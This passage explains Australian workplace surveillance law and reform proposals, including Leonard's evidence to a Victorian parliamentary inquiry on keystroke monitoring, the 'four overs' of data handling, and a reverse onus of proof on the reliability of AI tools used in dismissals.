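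Another way to address employees' weak bargaining position is to let them bargain as a group. German employers must agree on camera and GPS monitoring with works councils, which represent the staff of a single workplace. But Australian unions told the inquiry that surveillance clauses rarely get into workplace agreements except in a few industries where unions are strong. Leonard's warehouse worker would probably benefit more from a legal standard that applies everywhere.

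"Reasonable" is vague, and employers would interpret it first. Leonard told LSJ that the law should give examples of legitimate purposes and encourage employers and workers to agree on the rest. If they couldn't, an independent party such as a privacy commissioner would review the dispute at low cost. An NSW parliamentary committee had proposed that employers apply to a magistrate before carrying out any surveillance. The Parliament of Victoria cited Leonard's written submission for the concern that this could be excessive and would burden employers and the courts.

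### Keystroke monitoring at home

Suppose Sam assesses insurance claims from his home in Sydney, and his employer wants to log the keystrokes on his work laptop. NSW law requires 14 days' notice but not consent, as Leonard explained in UNSW BusinessThink's *The legal do's (and don'ts) of hybrid workplace surveillance*, and it allows monitoring at home if the employee is using equipment or services that the employer pays for. After two weeks, the software starts recording everything Sam types, including a lunchtime message to his doctor. Nobody has had to consider whether keystrokes are a sensible measure of his work, and requiring his consent would change little because he would sign the form.

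A fair and reasonable test applies to the data use itself, whether or not the person agreed to it. Under this test, the answer depends on what the employer wants the data for. Some security software learns a person's typing pattern and raises an alarm when somebody else seems to be using the account. Leonard accepted this as a legitimate use. Sam's employer could probably justify it if the software stored the typing pattern but not the text, and only security staff saw the alarms.

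Counting keystrokes to measure productivity is harder to justify. An assessor spends much of the day reading files and talking on the phone, so a low count may only mean that a claim was difficult. The employer already knows how many claims Sam settles and how many of his decisions customers challenge. Those figures measure his work more directly and intrude less, so counting keystrokes would probably fail the necessity test.

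Leonard told the Parliament of Victoria that targeted keystroke monitoring may be appropriate in some disciplinary cases. For example, if an employee began missing deadlines and not answering calls, the employer might log his keystrokes for two weeks after telling him why. Leonard was more permissive than some other experts. The Parliament cited a British think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research, in warning that employers might struggle to justify keystroke monitoring, especially of people at home. The Parliament also found that surveillance was unlikely to improve productivity much.

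### The four overs

Leonard told the inquiry that organisations have four common problems with data, which he called the "four overs". Overcollection means gathering more than the purpose requires, such as recording everything Sam types when his typing pattern would be enough. Overexposure means letting too many people in the organisation see the data. This leads to overuse, as when a human resources officer finds the security logs and starts ranking staff by them. Over-retention means keeping the logs long after anyone needs them, so a hacker can still steal them years later. Leonard thought that dealing with these problems would reduce most privacy and security risks but not eliminate them.

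Rachel Dixon, a deputy commissioner at the state's information regulator, gave the inquiry an example of how to control overexposure. Her office has security cameras, but two people must open the footage together, and only after a specific incident. When a building worker set off an alarm, staff used the footage to check whether he had seen anything confidential. She warned that running cameras this way takes a lot of management time.

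Dixon also said that employers often keep the fingerprints or face scans of former staff because deleting them costs money, and that nobody finds out until there is a breach. Judging whether the original collection was reasonable would not reveal this. Dixon thought a regulator would have to carry out random audits.

### Discipline and dismissal

Wayne Farnham, a member of the committee, told Leonard that unions opposed using surveillance to discipline or dismiss people. The nurses' union wanted to keep surveillance evidence out of disciplinary procedures. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, which represents 40 unions, wanted to stop employers from taking any action against workers based on surveillance.

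According to the Parliament of Victoria, the unions' two main complaints were that employers installed monitoring for one purpose, such as safety, then quietly used it to judge performance, and that they relied on recordings that accused employees couldn't see and so couldn't explain. A video of an employee standing idle, for example, may not show that she was waiting for a delivery.

Leonard preferred controls to a blanket ban. He told the Parliament of Victoria that many human resources departments have unlimited access to computer logs but lack the skills to tell whether the logs are reliable. He wanted the law to make employers restrict that access, notify the employee before making a decision, give the employee a reasonable chance to respond, and keep any penalty proportionate to the conduct. Farnham had contrasted an employee caught stealing with one seen having a three-minute chat.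 Leonard's rules would let an employer dismiss the thief but make it hard to punish the one who chatted, whereas a ban would protect both.

His answer works well for theft but is weaker for routine monitoring. Whether a penalty is proportionate is a matter of degree, and a dismissed worker has to argue about it after losing the job. Controls also need enforcement, but NSW has no dedicated regulator for its workplace surveillance law, and nobody had brought a successful prosecution despite complaints to the state's privacy commissioner.

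The Australian Capital Territory has a stricter version of Leonard's approach. Employees there can ask in writing for the surveillance records about them, and an employer who refuses cannot use those records against them. The employer can still rely on footage of a theft, but has to show it to the accused employee if asked.

### Proving that the AI was reliable

When the committee asked about AI, Leonard said that most AI tools help a person make a decision, so the law should make that person think hard about whether to trust the tool. He proposed a reverse onus of proof, under which anyone who used AI in a decision would have to show that it was "reliable for the reliance that they placed upon it". At present, he said, the person suing effectively has to prove that the AI was unreliable.

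Suppose Priya works from home for a bookkeeping firm with 12 staff. Software reports that she is inactive for ten hours a week, and the firm dismisses her for claiming hours she did not work. Under the approach Leonard criticised, Priya has to show that the software makes mistakes, but she has no copy of it and its vendor keeps its methods secret. If neither side can prove whether the software is accurate, she loses that point. A reverse onus would require the firm to prove that the software is accurate or justify the dismissal with other evidence.

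Australian employment law already has a similar rule for some dismissals. Under the Fair Work Act, if a worker claims that her employer dismissed her for a prohibited reason, such as belonging to a union, the employer has to prove that this was not the reason. Leonard's proposal would apply the same idea to the reliability of a tool, and he did not limit it to employment.

Leonard did not tell the committee how reliable a tool would need to be, but his wording ties the required reliability to how the tool is used, so a general claim of accuracy would not be enough. In a hypothetical example, a company tests its software on 210 workers, 10 of whom are falsely claiming hours. The software catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the 200 honest workers. It classifies 199 of the 210 workers correctly, or 95 per cent, yet more than half of the people it flags are honest. A flag might be enough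 reason for a manager to ask a worker what happened, but it is far too weak a basis for dismissal.

A firm with 12 staff could not run a study like that, but it could check 30 of the periods when the software recorded Priya as inactive against her phone records, calendar and finished work. If 12 of them were calls with clients, the firm would know not to rely on the software. It could also ask the seller for test results and keep a record of Priya's explanation. This might take a day or two.

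Even a two-day check of the software could be a burden. Master Electricians Australia told the Parliament of Victoria inquiry that its members, mostly smaller businesses, often lack the resources to comply with broad and complex regulation. But a firm that can't spare the two days could leave the software out of decisions about dismissal.

The rule would probably not deter many useful tools, because the amount of proof should depend on what the tool is for. If software locks Sam's account after some unusual typing and asks him to ring the IT department, a mistake means only that he has to make a phone call. The employer would need much less evidence to lock his account than to dismiss him.

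However, a firm might give up a fairly good tool and rely on poor human judgement, because a manager who dismissed Priya on a hunch would not have to prove that his hunches were reliable. Employers could also deny that the AI had influenced them. To prevent this, the law would have to make them record what the manager saw before deciding and let the worker see that record.

### AI that limits surveillance

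Leonard also told the Parliament of Victoria that AI could protect privacy. Some security cameras sold in ordinary shops could already run AI models, often four, inside the camera. A warehouse camera could detect that somebody had fallen and send only an alert, so head office staff would have no video to misuse or keep too long. But the same camera could recognise faces and record every worker's breaks. Leonard accepted that the benefit depends on the right controls over who can see the information.

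His other example was synthetic data, artificial records with the same general patterns as real ones. An employer could use it to study workplace injuries without giving analysts anyone's actual file. Leonard said it removes personal identifiers quickly and on a large scale, although synthetic records that copy unusual cases too closely can still identify people. He was optimistic that AI could improve privacy "if and when well done, which it usually is not today".

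### The inquiry's recommendations and the government's response

The Victorian parliamentary committee published its report on 13 May 2025 with 18 recommendations. The first was a new law requiring employers to prove, through a risk assessment, that any surveillance is reasonable, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate objective. This is very close to what Leonard had proposed, but the state's information regulator and several unions had argued for the same principles, so his influence is hard to judge. The committee also quoted his "four overs" at length before recommending new rules on data handling. It wanted employees to have access to the data about them, but did not recommend a ban on using surveillance for discipline.

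The committee gave the reverse onus only one sentence, as an alternative. It recommended instead that a person with the proper authority review any automated decision based on surveillance data that could significantly affect a worker. This is easier for employers to understand and could catch a mistake before anyone loses a job. But a reviewer who knows nothing about the software's errors may approve whatever it recommends. Leonard's rule would give the employer a reason to learn about those errors, so the two ideas would probably work better together.

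Business groups had asked the committee to wait until federal privacy reform was clearer. The committee decided Victoria should act first because there was no guarantee of when federal changes would come or whether they would protect workers.

In November 2025, the Victorian Government supported 15 recommendations in principle and left three for further review, according to its *Workplace Surveillance*. Its formal response (2025) defines "support in principle" as general support for a recommendation's aim, but not necessarily for the proposed method.

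The government accepted that employers should have to justify surveillance, but had not decided whether to write a new Act or amend existing ones. It made a weaker commitment on human review, saying it would consider changes to its voluntary standards for gig-work platforms and discuss workers' rights with the federal government. In early 2026 the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth wrote in *Victorian Government backs landmark workplace surveillance reforms* that the matter was firmly on the state's legislative agenda, but the government's formal response gave no date for a bill.

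### Federal law in late 2026

Leonard had told the inquiry that federal privacy law was moving towards a fair and reasonable test. The amendments the federal Parliament passed in November 2024 did not include one, but they did let people sue over serious invasions of privacy. A worker who sues must prove that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy and that the invasion was intentional or reckless.

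The 2024 amendments also require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to state in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, what kinds of significant decisions they automate and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. The organisations won't have to show that their systems are reliable. For most people, the change will mean another notice to read, a kind of protection Leonard considered inadequate.

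On 31 August 2026 the federal government published a draft privacy bill that contains a fair and reasonable test. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026), from the Attorney-General's portfolio, said that companies would no longer be able to justify collecting more information than they need or using it in ways people would never expect. Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms* said that organisations would have to assess whether their data handling is fair and reasonable in practice. The bill would also strengthen the standards for consent, so it would add to the old model rather than replace it.

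Public consultation closed on 18 September. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026) described the bill as still subject to further government consideration. The government does not appear to have introduced it in Parliament by early December.

The bill may do little for employees like Sam and Priya. The Privacy Act exempts employee records held by private employers, and most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less. The government's announcement did not list removing either exemption among its main reforms. If both remain, most employers will not have to apply the new test to records about their own staff.

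Australia has also stepped back from a general law on AI. On 5 September 2024 the federal government published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails", or safety and accountability duties for those who develop or deploy AI. They include human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions that affect them. The government proposed the same day to make guardrails mandatory for high-risk uses, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it relied mainly on existing laws. Leonard did not mention the guardrails in his evidence to the inquiry, and there is no known statement in his own name for or against making them mandatory.
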